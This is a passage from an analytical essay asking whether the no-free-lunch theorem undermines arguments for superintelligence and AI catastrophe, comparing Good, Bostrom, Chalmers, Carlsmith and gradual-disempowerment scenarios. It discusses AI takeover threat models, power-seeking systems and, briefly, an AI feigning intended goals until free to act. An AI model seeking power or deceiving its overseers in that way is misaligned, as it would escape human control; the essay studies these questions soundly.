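| 70 heads, no pattern | 1,000 | 1,789 | 372 | 373 |
| Heads and tails alternating | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 500 heads, no pattern | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 | 1,006 |

Laplace's rule uses only five bits more than the rule designed for that coin when there are 730 heads, and more than 1,400 fewer when there are 70. The pattern-spotter uses one bit more than Laplace's rule when there is no pattern, and a thousand fewer when there is one. A more general predictor, in Yudkowsky's sense, does nearly as well as a narrower one wherever the narrower one does well, and also does well in many places where the narrower one fails. The ladder is consistent with the theorem because the more general predictor isn't better everywhere.

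The small losses don't depend on which sequences were chosen. On any 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule finishes at most log₂(1,001), or about ten bits, behind any rule that always states the same percentage. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for predictors that combine others. If such a predictor gives one of the predictors it combines an initial weight of w and updates by Bayes's rule, it never falls more than −log₂(w) bits behind that one. The pattern-spotter gives Laplace's rule an initial weight of one half, so it never falls more than one bit behind that rule.

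The last row of the table shows how much a general rule loses in a random world, where all 2^1,000 sequences are equally likely. Laplace's rule does worse than always predicting 50% on about 99% of them, though never by more than five bits. On the other 1% it does better, by as much as 990 bits, because the 50% rule still predicts 50% after a thousand heads in a row. (The exact tie in the theorem holds for right-or-wrong guesses. Under this penalty, always predicting 50% has a better average in a random world than any other rule.) Yudkowsky describes generality as "not all that expensive".

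Nobody could build a predictor that learns every computable sequence, because every computable predictor fails on at least one. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The proof constructs a sequence of coin flips, at each step choosing an outcome to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, but a program containing a copy of the predictor could forecast it perfectly. A commenter on *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* recalls trying something similar at school, when he looked for the least natural string of bits. He started with 1, 0, 0 and got stuck, because deliberately breaking every pattern would eventually become the simplest explanation of the string.

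The lack of a best predictor doesn't stop predictors from improving. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gordon Belot, who found that, in several versions of this prediction problem, for every computable method there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in some further cases. So if human prediction follows a computable rule, something could be strictly more general than a human. But the further cases might be sequences that nobody would ever encounter or care about.

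### Chimpanzees and octopuses

Yudkowsky also tests Chollet's argument by applying it to humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains, like human brains, are finite, specialised, and dependent on a body and an environment, and the theorem applies to both. If these facts meant that nothing could be far more capable than a human, they would also mean that humans could not be far more capable than chimpanzees. Yet humans have built rockets and walked on the Moon, which no chimpanzee could do. So the argument is either invalid or missing a premise that is true of machines and humans but false of humans and chimpanzees.

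He makes a similar reply to Chollet's evidence about people with very high IQs. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the individual genes. Complex abilities therefore tend to be common to a whole species, and geniuses have roughly the same brain design as everyone else. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so we can learn little from his career about what such a brain could do.

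Chollet could try to supply the missing premise. He thinks that human abilities lie mostly in culture and tools that people have built up over generations. If that is what separates us from chimpanzees, an AI might join that process without opening a new gap. Yudkowsky replies that brains still limit how fast the process runs. He guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but couldn't run new physical experiments might speed up AI progress by a factor of 50. We can't test that guess by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The comparison shows only that the theorem allows another large gap.

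Yudkowsky takes Chollet to be saying, roughly, that there is no sense in which a human is absolutely smarter than an octopus. He is willing to grant this, but points out that "we have nuclear weapons and octopodes don't". If a machine had a similar advantage over us, it would be just as worrying whether or not we called the difference an "intelligence gap". This is the *subset claim* in practical form, with J containing the abilities that lead to control over weapons, resources and other agents.

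Chollet asked whether a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky suggests that the part of the brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always predicts 73%, unable to learn anything else. Or it might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also predicts 73%, since (72 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.73, but can still change. If the coin is then replaced with one that lands heads 7% of the time, Laplace's rule will predict about 13% after a thousand more flips and about 8% after ten thousand. So a strong initial bias may slow learning without preventing it.

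Even if the motor cortex can't adapt, people have other ways to learn. They drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did, and could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. Yudkowsky accepts that any general learner needs some experience before it can handle a specific problem, but he denies that the amount must be large. Even if an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body, it would still end up able to do so.

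### Counting only the problems that matter

In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks readers to imagine a single AI that does all the world's research and development, printing original scientific papers in every field every few minutes. He then supposes that everyone in that system could think a thousand times faster, clone themselves with all their knowledge, or summon copies of any expert who ever lived, including "an army of John Von Neumanns". Byrnes notes that each upgrade is compatible with the theorem, and that nobody would hesitate to call the result superintelligent.

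He is right, because the theorem for search compares algorithms after the same number of tries and ignores how long those tries take. A system that thinks faster, or runs more copies to try more candidates, gains an advantage that the theorem doesn't measure. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, likewise argues that scientific discovery would accelerate if one could simulate a population of average humans with more people and at a higher speed. But compatibility with the theorem doesn't show that such a system can be built.

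The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, writing in The Intrinsic Perspective, tries to strengthen the objection. He admits that the theorem covers all possible problems regardless of how likely they are, so he relies instead on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", which holds that adapting to one task makes a system worse at others, even in the real world. He compares superintelligence to an organism that would tolerate more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He argues that nobody could build such an organism, though one can define it, and that likewise no single brain can play perfect Go, factor enormous numbers, tell a funny story and plan world domination.

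*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog reply to Hoel, accepts that trade-offs exist but counts only performance on problems "relevant to manipulating the world". An AI that is hopeless at comedy could still be dangerous if it did better than people at *power-relevant tasks*, such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion, in which superior skill gives influence over the world.

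The reply also uses Hoel's principle against him. If every ability comes at the expense of others, then humans have given up some abilities to gain many that a machine doesn't need. A human brain has to run on little energy, shed its heat and fit through a birth canal. Its neurons are already close to the size below which they would start misfiring at random. It also evolved for life in groups, where being likeable can work as well as being right. An artificial system could trade all of this for better reasoning. But the author concedes that we don't know very well which skills give power over the world, so we can't say how favourable the trade would be.

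The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* grants that, with equal resources, a program built for one task will probably beat a general one at that task. For example, a chess program can store a table of good openings, but no program can store one for every possible game. A developer with a larger budget can still combine many specialized programs into one system, so the trade-off only makes a general system more expensive.

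Hoel still holds to his principle. In a later note on the essay, he accepts that individual AI agents now do well at multiple tasks and expects to see AI equal to humans in his lifetime, but he still doubts that it will have "genie-like" powers.

### Do real problems share a structure?

These replies depend on two easily conflated claims: that the world has structure a learner can exploit, and that an AI can exploit it better than people can. In *What are the no free lunch theorems* (2025), AISafety.info makes both claims in one sentence, writing that the theorems haven't stopped humans from using the universe's structure and "won't prevent artificial systems from doing so much more effectively". Evidence that the structure exists does not show that AI will exploit it better than people.

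*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence of structure, measured by compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, the quantity K in Legg and Hutter's formula. Nearly all random data is incompressible. If every string of n bits is equally likely, the chance that a program at least k bits shorter outputs the string is at most 2^(1−k). For a saving of 100 bits, that is less than one in 10^29.

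Real data is far from random. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the labels in ordinary tables of data and in two standard collections of small photographs. They then added up the sizes of the compressed network, the code to run it and the corrections for its mistakes. For most of the tables and for the photographs, the total was well below the space needed to list the labels one by one, which would almost never happen with random labels.

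Another experiment resembles LeCun's trick with the optic nerve. Convolutional networks are designed for images and rely on neighbouring pixels being related. Researchers fed them tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turning each column into a pixel, so the position of the pixels carried no meaning. The networks still predicted well. The researchers attribute nearly all of this success to the networks' tendency towards simple solutions, because a mathematical bound based only on simplicity came close to the error rates they measured.

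They also generated number sequences from short formulas (such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on) and measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3.

GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random settings. Across 100,000 samples of 100 bits each, these models also produced simpler sequences than coin flips would, so some of the inductive bias comes from the network's design. This bias doesn't evade the theorem, since an untrained network that completes ten-bit strings is still right exactly half the time, averaged over all such strings.

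Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of data, so people needn't design a new learner for each. Choosing between learners also takes little data. Someone who tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best can be more than 99% sure that its error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of the one measured. They also note that transformers, the design behind GPT-3, do a bounded amount of computation on each input and fail on some simple problems with recursive structure.

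Later work has supported the link between networks and simplicity but raised doubts about what it explains. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, a standard practice in training, amounts to a strong preference for short programs. But it acknowledges that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that one could choose a language that makes almost any finite dataset look simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the preference for simplicity as one more inductive bias, and the choice of language as part of that bias. Its authors know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity, in any such sense, with accurate prediction.

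Sterkenburg has a related doubt about Solomonoff induction. The proof that it learns every computable pattern requires only that it give *some* weight to every program, so it isn't clear what the extra weight on short programs contributes.

The experiments still show that the networks' bias matches a lot of real data, but this match is an empirical finding, and no theorem guarantees it.

Some impossibility results remain relevant even though the world has structure. In Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, Yudkowsky describes the second law of thermodynamics as a kind of no-free-lunch theorem, and it does prevent anyone from building a perpetual-motion machine. One has to check whether each theorem's conditions hold in this world.

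### The problem of induction

Past data had structure, but Hume argued that neither logic nor experience can justify expecting the same of future data. There is no contradiction in supposing that the pattern will break tomorrow, and the experience that it has always held so far is a reason only if one already assumes that the future resembles the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of the point about logic. The theorems show that for any method that works from data alone, there are possible situations in which it fails.

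Wolpert concludes that whoever uses a learning algorithm must show that the real distribution of problems suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform distribution is also an assumption, which Wolpert has not justified.

Their own answer begins by pointing to a mistake that the philosopher Elliott Sober found in Hume. Hume moved from the claim that every inference from experience needs some assumption to the claim that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". That doesn't follow, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that one person is everyone's mother. In practice, people rely on local assumptions and can argue about each separately.

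Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply this to methods that take a model as an input. The model contains the local assumptions, and the method provably does well relative to it. For example, the model for Laplace's rule is that every coin flip has the same unknown chance of heads. If that is true, the rule's predictions approach the real chance, while those of a rule that lowered its estimate after each head would not. Anyone with reason to believe the model therefore has reason to prefer Laplace's rule. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the model is false and the guarantee doesn't apply.

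As Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit, this doesn't refute Hume, because the reasons for believing a model come from earlier observations, which rely on further assumptions, and so on without end. But their account fits how scientists argue. A statistician asks whether these particular coin flips are independent, and nobody expects her to prove first that nature is uniform.

Hume's problem of induction applies equally to people and machines. A person who expects bread to be nourishing tomorrow has no more of a guarantee than a neural network that has learned the same regularity. If the lack of a guarantee were a reason to think AI will fail, it would be an equally good reason to think people will. It would also undermine any forecast that humans will stay in control because they always have.

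Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention one possible difference. The theorems cover definite rules that lead from data to conclusions, and perhaps everyday or scientific reasoning involves something informal that no rule captures. If so, the theorems would not apply to people. But that would not guarantee that human reasoning succeeds, and Hume's original argument was about human reasoning.

### Whether an AI could use the structure better than people

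This is an empirical question that the reply to the no-free-lunch objection does not answer. Yudkowsky says at the outset that he is only judging whether Chollet's arguments against an intelligence explosion are valid, not making the whole case for one. Goldblum and colleagues compared neural networks with chance and with one another, but not with people.

Yudkowsky mostly asks questions about what a superhuman AI might do, such as whether it couldn't "eat the stock market", solve protein folding and build its own biology, or achieve something by thinking a million times faster than we do. These are fair challenges to someone who rules out such feats, but they aren't evidence that an AI could accomplish them. His main concrete example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go and surpassed human players, but this establishes superhuman ability in only one board game.

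The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose article on "the myth of a superhuman AI" prompted Hoel's essay, asked why humans could not already be at or near the maximum of intelligence. The biological constraints described in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* are a reasonable answer, because they make it unlikely that evolution reached the best possible design for research or strategy. But they give no estimate of how much better a different design would be.

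Yudkowsky uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of assuming that anything with a limit is safe. A supernova's heat is finite, for example, but a fireproof suit wouldn't protect anyone from it. The opposite mistake is to assume that a limit must be far away because nobody has proved that it is near. For a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, with each flip independent of the others, no predictor can expect a penalty below 841 bits over a thousand flips. A superintelligence would do no better than someone who knew the odds and said "73%" every time. The ladder doesn't show which real tasks are like that coin.

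## How much generality the main risk arguments require

Replies to the no-free-lunch objection assume that arguments about AI risk need only relative generality, and this is mostly true. The arguments compare machines with humans on tasks that humans do, so the theorem doesn't contradict them. But they differ greatly in how many tasks they cover and how far machines must surpass humans. One idea about superintelligence does conflict with the theorem if it covers every possible problem.

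### Better than people at nearly everything

The oldest of these arguments comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

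Good's comparator is the cleverest individual, and his range is everything people do with their intellects. This is the everywhere claim from earlier, in which the machine beats its rival on every problem in H, the human environments. Good adds a large margin. If d is that margin, his definition requires that

S(a, f) ≥ S(h, f) + d for every f in H.

Problems outside H don't matter. Taken literally, though, the definition fails on a trivial case. It requires a machine to far surpass people at every task in H, but no machine can do that at noughts and crosses, because a competent person never loses.

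Good's argument requires much less generality than his definition, because the only activity he uses to get from the first machine to the explosion is machine design. A machine that was bad at poetry but designed machines far better than people do would serve just as well, so the argument needs only a subset claim about a single task. The weak point is the comparison with "any man", because teams and whole industries design computers. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still design worse computers than a large company does. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a much stronger comparator, defining an intelligence explosion as a fairly rapid process that leads from human-level AI to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole".

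In the best-known definition, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a superintelligence is a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Carlsmith 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*). "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, such as noughts and crosses, and "of interest" leaves out problems that nobody cares about. The definition is therefore a subset claim, and the subset is nearly all of H.

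To explain how such a system might gain control, Bostrom uses a shorter list of six "superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He argues that a system with only the first could use it to acquire the others, so his argument, like Good's, can start from one skill.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. It describes a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome), except on problems where people already do about as well as possible. This description covers about as wide a range of tasks as Bostrom's, and it also compares the superintelligence with individual humans.

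### One skill that improves itself

Comparing intellects across so many tasks is awkward if there is no single measure of intelligence. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo mentions to Filan a parody paper on the impossibility of "supersized machines". Its joke is that nothing can be bigger than a human, because size has several dimensions, such as height, weight and width.

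A lorry is bigger than a person in every dimension, so we can call it bigger without deciding which dimension matters most. Similarly, a machine that beats people on every problem in H has a higher average score than people under any weights w(f). If it trails on even one problem, putting nearly all the weight on that problem will put its average behind. Anyone who calls a machine "more intelligent" when it beats people on only some problems therefore has to say which tasks matter.

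Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first sets this difficulty aside and assumes that a measure of intelligence exists. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He then rebuilds the argument without a measure of intelligence, using three assumptions.

- There is a self-amplifying capacity, G. Systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it.
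- People can create a system with more G than they have.
- A large enough increase in G brings an increase in some other capacity that people care about, W. (Chalmers calls it H, a letter that here already stands for the human environments.)

His example of G is programming ability, and W might be a specific kind of reasoning. He lists doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and bringing about world peace among the capacities people care about.

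The argument then takes only a few lines. Let G(n) be the amount of G in generation n, with people as generation 0, and let G′(n) be the most G that generation n can give to a system it creates. People create generation 1, which has δ times as much G as they do, where δ is greater than 1. Then

G′(1) ≥ δG′(0) ≥ δG(1).

The first step is the self-amplifying assumption: δ times the capacity brings at least δ times the ability to create it. The second holds because people did create generation 1, so G′(0) is at least G(1). Generation 1 can therefore create a generation 2 with at least δ times its own G. Repeating the step gives

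G(n) ≥ δⁿG(0),

provided each generation creates the best successor it can. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase in G takes 49 generations. If W becomes impressive only after a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73.

Chalmers also weakens the assumptions so that they need to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as the argument requires. Systems with more G don't need to have more W themselves, as long as they are better at creating systems that do. For example, a brilliant designer of machines might be unhappy but able to design happy machines.

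This argument requires very little generality. It compares machines with people on only one skill, G, and extends to other skills only as far as they improve with G. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out such a skill. But how alarming the argument is depends on those other skills, since a machine that became extremely good at programming and at nothing else would be a poor strategist. Chalmers says that how strongly other skills correlate with G is an open question.

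### Tasks that bring power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in six steps, starting with the premise that it will become possible and affordable to build systems with three properties. The first property, advanced capability, means outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This is another version of the subset claim, with power-relevant tasks as the subset and the best humans as the comparator.

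He says explicitly that the condition doesn't require human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence. It also doesn't require a single system that does everything, because he allows many smaller systems working together, so a collection of specialists would qualify if it could almost fully automate the tasks.

The other two properties rule out more systems. One is that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The other is that this model represents the effects of gaining or losing power about as well as a human could, so the comparison is again with humans. Carlsmith points out that AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, lacks this last property because its model covers only the Go board.

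Carlsmith admits that his modest premise includes systems that might not be very threatening, even all together. He calls the condition closer to necessary for danger than sufficient, and he doubts that any threshold is both. The skills that bring power also change with society and technology. He prefers a stricter threshold, at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he doesn't think the danger depends on reaching it. A sceptic can therefore accept his first premise and still deny that beating the best humans at, say, hacking would bring anyone close to taking over the world. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't help settle that disagreement, because it is about how people or machines gain power.

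In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the usual case for an AI catastrophe before criticising it, and gives two ways in which superhuman systems might prevail. They might destroy humanity quickly, either because they become extraordinarily intelligent or because highly destructive ideas are available to "minds only mildly beyond our own". Or they might slowly accumulate power and resources, because their greater intelligence would win them more than people get. The fast route might need only a small lead in technology design and the slow one needs a lasting advantage, but neither needs an advantage on every possible problem.

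Generality also would not have to arrive all at once. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel describes it as a matter of degree. Individual systems may gradually handle more tasks, and by the time one can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most of those things. Other systems might have transformed the world before then. But Garfinkel uses this picture to criticise the classic arguments, many of which involve a sudden jump in one system's abilities. If progress is gradual, people will probably see smaller failures first and have time to prepare.

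### Competitive, or merely useful

Some arguments do not require machines to be better than people at anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control through ordinary economic and political competition, without a jump in capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AI to seize power. It would be enough for machines to become more competitive than humans "in almost all societal functions", including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

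The argument starts from the observation that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. People can buy coffee because someone needs their work and pays them for it. If AI does the work, workers lose that income, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to care what citizens want. Firms and officials that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. Companies that profit from the change can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

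"More competitive" is a weaker condition than "better", because it includes price. Suppose S is the value of some work in money and c is its cost. An employer who cares only about profit prefers the machine if

S(a, f) − c(a, f) > S(h, f) − c(h, f).

A human translator might produce work worth £100 to a firm and cost £60, while a program produces work worth only £80 and costs £5. The firm gains £40 from the human and £75 from the program, so it chooses the program even though the human translates better.

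The gradual disempowerment argument requires much more breadth than Carlsmith's, because people who did essential work that machines couldn't do well and cheaply would keep an income and could still go on strike. Many specialised programs could together provide this breadth, so no single system has to be general. Very cheap machines that are slightly worse than people at everything could cause gradual disempowerment without meeting Carlsmith's condition. Systems that were superhuman at research and strategy could meet his condition, but they might not cause gradual disempowerment if they couldn't replace most workers.

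Other writers on this scenario also leave the level of skill open. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies risks by several features and lists the competency behind gradual loss of control as "variable". In its example, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption may be wrong, but no-free-lunch gives no reason to expect an interruption, because it compares methods with each other and doesn't address how fast engineers will improve them.

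Deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack or the release of a new bioweapon, requires the least generality. One dangerous skill might do. The comparison isn't even between a machine and a person. It is between a person p with the AI and the same person without it, on one harmful task f:

S(p + a, f) − S(p, f).

Suppose, for illustration, that an expert attempting some attack would succeed 40% of the time and a novice 1% of the time, and that advice from an AI raises the novice's chance to 10%. If 200 novices try, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 2 to 20, even though the novices are still less capable than experts and the AI might be unable to carry out the attack by itself. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what each attack does and how well others can defend against it, perhaps with AI of their own.

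No-free-lunch offers no comfort here, because a tool that fits one dangerous problem is all that a misuser needs.

### Growth without limit

Some claims about superintelligence go further than any of these arguments, such as the claim that self-improvement has no upper limit. In the formula δⁿG(0), G eventually passes any level. Progress could even speed up. Chalmers imagines a machine that takes two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If every later machine makes the same improvements, each generation takes half as long to produce as the one before, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years.

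Chalmers doesn't believe that this could literally happen, because the laws of physics impose limits. The numbers become absurd well before infinity. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations, and by then the machines would be running about 560 trillion times as fast as the first. His argument still holds because it needs only enough generations for machines to far exceed human intelligence. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't provide the limit, because the growth is in one capacity.

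A more practical objection is that each improvement may lead to a smaller one. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, even if self-improvement continues forever. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expects each percentage gain to be at least as large as the one before. He argues that even small differences in human ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

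Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis depends on unsupported growth assumptions, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for scepticism. Yudkowsky, who believes in an intelligence explosion, also treats the question as one of growth rates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, specifically how much a system gains by reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. Diminishing returns are a better reason to doubt an intelligence explosion than the no-free-lunch theorem.

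### An AI with no flaws that people could find

Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that is *efficient* relative to humans requires more generality in another way. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an efficient agent as one that never makes a real error that you can systematically predict, and it distinguishes epistemic from instrumental efficiency.

- Epistemic efficiency concerns beliefs. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you could, it could have used the same reasoning to correct itself.
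- Instrumental efficiency concerns actions. By the agent's own preferences, its strategy does at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

If this holds relative to all of humanity in every domain, Arbital calls the agent simply "efficient" and almost surely superintelligent.

This claim is still relative to humans. An efficient agent can make mistakes, as long as no human could have predicted them, and it can miss strategies that no human could find. Arbital's analogy is the stock market, where the prices of large companies are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction they will be wrong next month.

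Although relative, efficiency is far harder to establish than a higher average. Let s(a, f) be the strategy the agent chooses in situation f, let U be its value by the agent's own preferences, and let M(f) be the set of all strategies that people could find in that situation. Instrumental efficiency across H requires that

U(s(a, f), f) ≥ U(s, f) for every s in M(f) and every f in H.

In an average, wins can make up for losses, but here a single better human idea counts as a failure. Suppose the machine faces 1,000 independent situations, and in each there is a 99% chance that nobody can improve on its strategy. Its average performance would be excellent, but the chance that nobody can improve on its strategy in any of the 1,000 is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of no failures, the machine would need a failure rate below 0.07% in each situation.

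The no-free-lunch theorem rules out one version of this idea. Suppose "every domain" meant every problem in 𝓕, including all the patternless ones, and the agent had to score at least as well as every person on each. Differences in score between the agent and any person cancel out over 𝓕, so an agent that never scores lower than a person must tie with that person on every problem. It can't tie with everyone if any two people score differently on even one problem. So the idea makes sense only if the domains are those of the actual world. Its supporters presumably mean this, but the restriction is essential here, unlike in the other arguments.

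Arbital acknowledges that no instrumentally efficient agent is known outside very limited domains. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is efficient within that game. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary person, who will never spot a real mistake in its play. But when the page was written, experts did not have to assume that every apparent mistake by a program was really a good move. Corporations are not efficient either. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, which suggests that investors had known for some time that the executive was a bad choice. Corporations also show that something can be very powerful without being efficient.

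A commenter on the page makes the same point about AI, objecting that few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency. He calls it sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost nothing. Someone replying to him concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", but defends the idea mainly as a quick answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something foolish. For example, if a human can see that plan Y would make more paperclips than plan X, then a machine built to make paperclips probably won't follow X.

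The idea therefore matters most to people who hope to stay safe by exploiting an AI's blind spots. An efficient AI has none that they could find. An AI that is merely much better than people on average may have some, but it could still win before anyone finds them.

Another commenter tries to prove that any superintelligence must be efficient. The commenter assumes that it corrects every bias it knows of, and that it is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. These assumptions do imply that humans can't predict an error it has missed. But the second assumption, that the machine is better than people at finding its own mistakes in every domain, is most of what the proof was supposed to show.

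### The premises compared

The last column of the table gives the effect of accepting the theorem in full.

| Argument or claim | Comparator | Tasks | Form of superiority | Effect of conceding the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Any individual, however clever | All human intellectual activities, though the explosion uses only machine design | Everywhere, by a large margin | None |
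| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans, without further detail | Virtually all domains of interest, with six "superpowers" for gaining control | Subset that is nearly the whole of H, by a large margin | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligence | Any individual human | Almost all prediction and steering | Subset that is nearly the whole of H, by a large margin | None |
| Chalmers's explosion without intelligence | People as creators of AI | One self-amplifying capacity and whatever rises with it | Subset, with a lead that grows | None, but the growth and the correlations need evidence |
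| Carlsmith's power-seeking AI | The best humans | Tasks that bring power today | Subset | None, and a group of specialised systems is enough |
| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | Human workers and decision-makers, including what they cost | Almost all functions in society | Better value for money, even if the work is worse | None, because many specialised systems could cover the range |
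| Deliberate misuse | The same person without the AI | One dangerous task | Useful help, even from a system worse than an expert | None |
| Unbounded self-improvement | Earlier generations of AI | The capacity that improves | Growth without limit | None, though physics rules it out |
| Efficiency relative to humans | The best that anyone could think of | Every domain | At least equal in every case | Rules out the version that covers all possible problems |

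### Goals and deployment

Capability is only one premise in these arguments, and in Carlsmith's it is far from the most doubtful. He gave a probability of about 65% that systems with his three properties would become possible and affordable by 2070, but his first estimate for the whole argument was only about 5%. The catastrophe can't happen without such systems, so his probability of catastrophe given that they become possible and affordable was about 8% (0.05/0.65). A year later he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, which would raise the conditional probability to more than 15% if the 65% stayed the same.

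The other premises account for the difference. People must have strong incentives to build and use such systems. It must be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. Some systems must then seek power on a large scale, and this must permanently disempower nearly everyone. Carlsmith's last premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps his argument onto its own list of claims, also treats capability, power-seeking and disempowerment separately.

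A system can be superhuman without having dangerous goals. Grace imagines a household robot that follows many simple rules, such as walking north when in the hallway. It might tidy very well without looking for new ways to keep houses tidy, let alone trying to control the world. An AI that runs a supermarket chain might plan and forecast brilliantly but never consider manipulating everyone's brains. Even a system that pursues a goal single-mindedly may have no use for power if the goal is short-term. For example, a player who wants to win a timed chess game already under way shouldn't use that time to raise money for better training.

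A common argument is that an AI will probably have dangerous goals because most possible goals would give a system a reason to seize control of everything. This resembles the weakest use of the no-free-lunch theorem. Garfinkel answers that counting possible designs is a poor way to predict which one people will build. For example, if an aeroplane has 100 windows that can each be open or closed, only one of the 2^100 combinations has them all closed, but engineers choose that one. Likewise, training might favour harmless goals even if they are rare among all possible goals.

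One reason to reject the no-free-lunch objection is that real problems aren't a uniform sample of all possible problems. Anyone who rejects it for that reason should be just as careful about inferring an AI's likely goals from a count of possible goals, because training doesn't sample goals uniformly either. The goals it produces could still be bad. Grace mentions the worry that a system might pretend to have the intended goals until it is free to act on others, but showing that this is likely requires evidence about training.

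Deployment decisions also matter. Carlsmith notes that tasks such as translating languages or classifying proteins don't seem to require a system that makes plans and understands power, so companies might automate a great deal without one. He still expects pressure to use such systems, because these abilities are useful for many other tasks.

Misuse requires a person with harmful aims and access to the system, but the AI needs no aims of its own. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI with bad goals either. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even if every system did what its designers intended, because the designers and their customers would still be under pressure to replace people.

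## Whether the relevant abilities come together

Many of the risk arguments depend on machines being good at several things, such as research, hacking, persuasion and strategy. A sceptic can doubt that these abilities will arrive together without relying on the no-free-lunch theorem. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, expressed that doubt in 2022 on Michaël Trazzi's podcast *The Inside View*.

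### Richards's intuition

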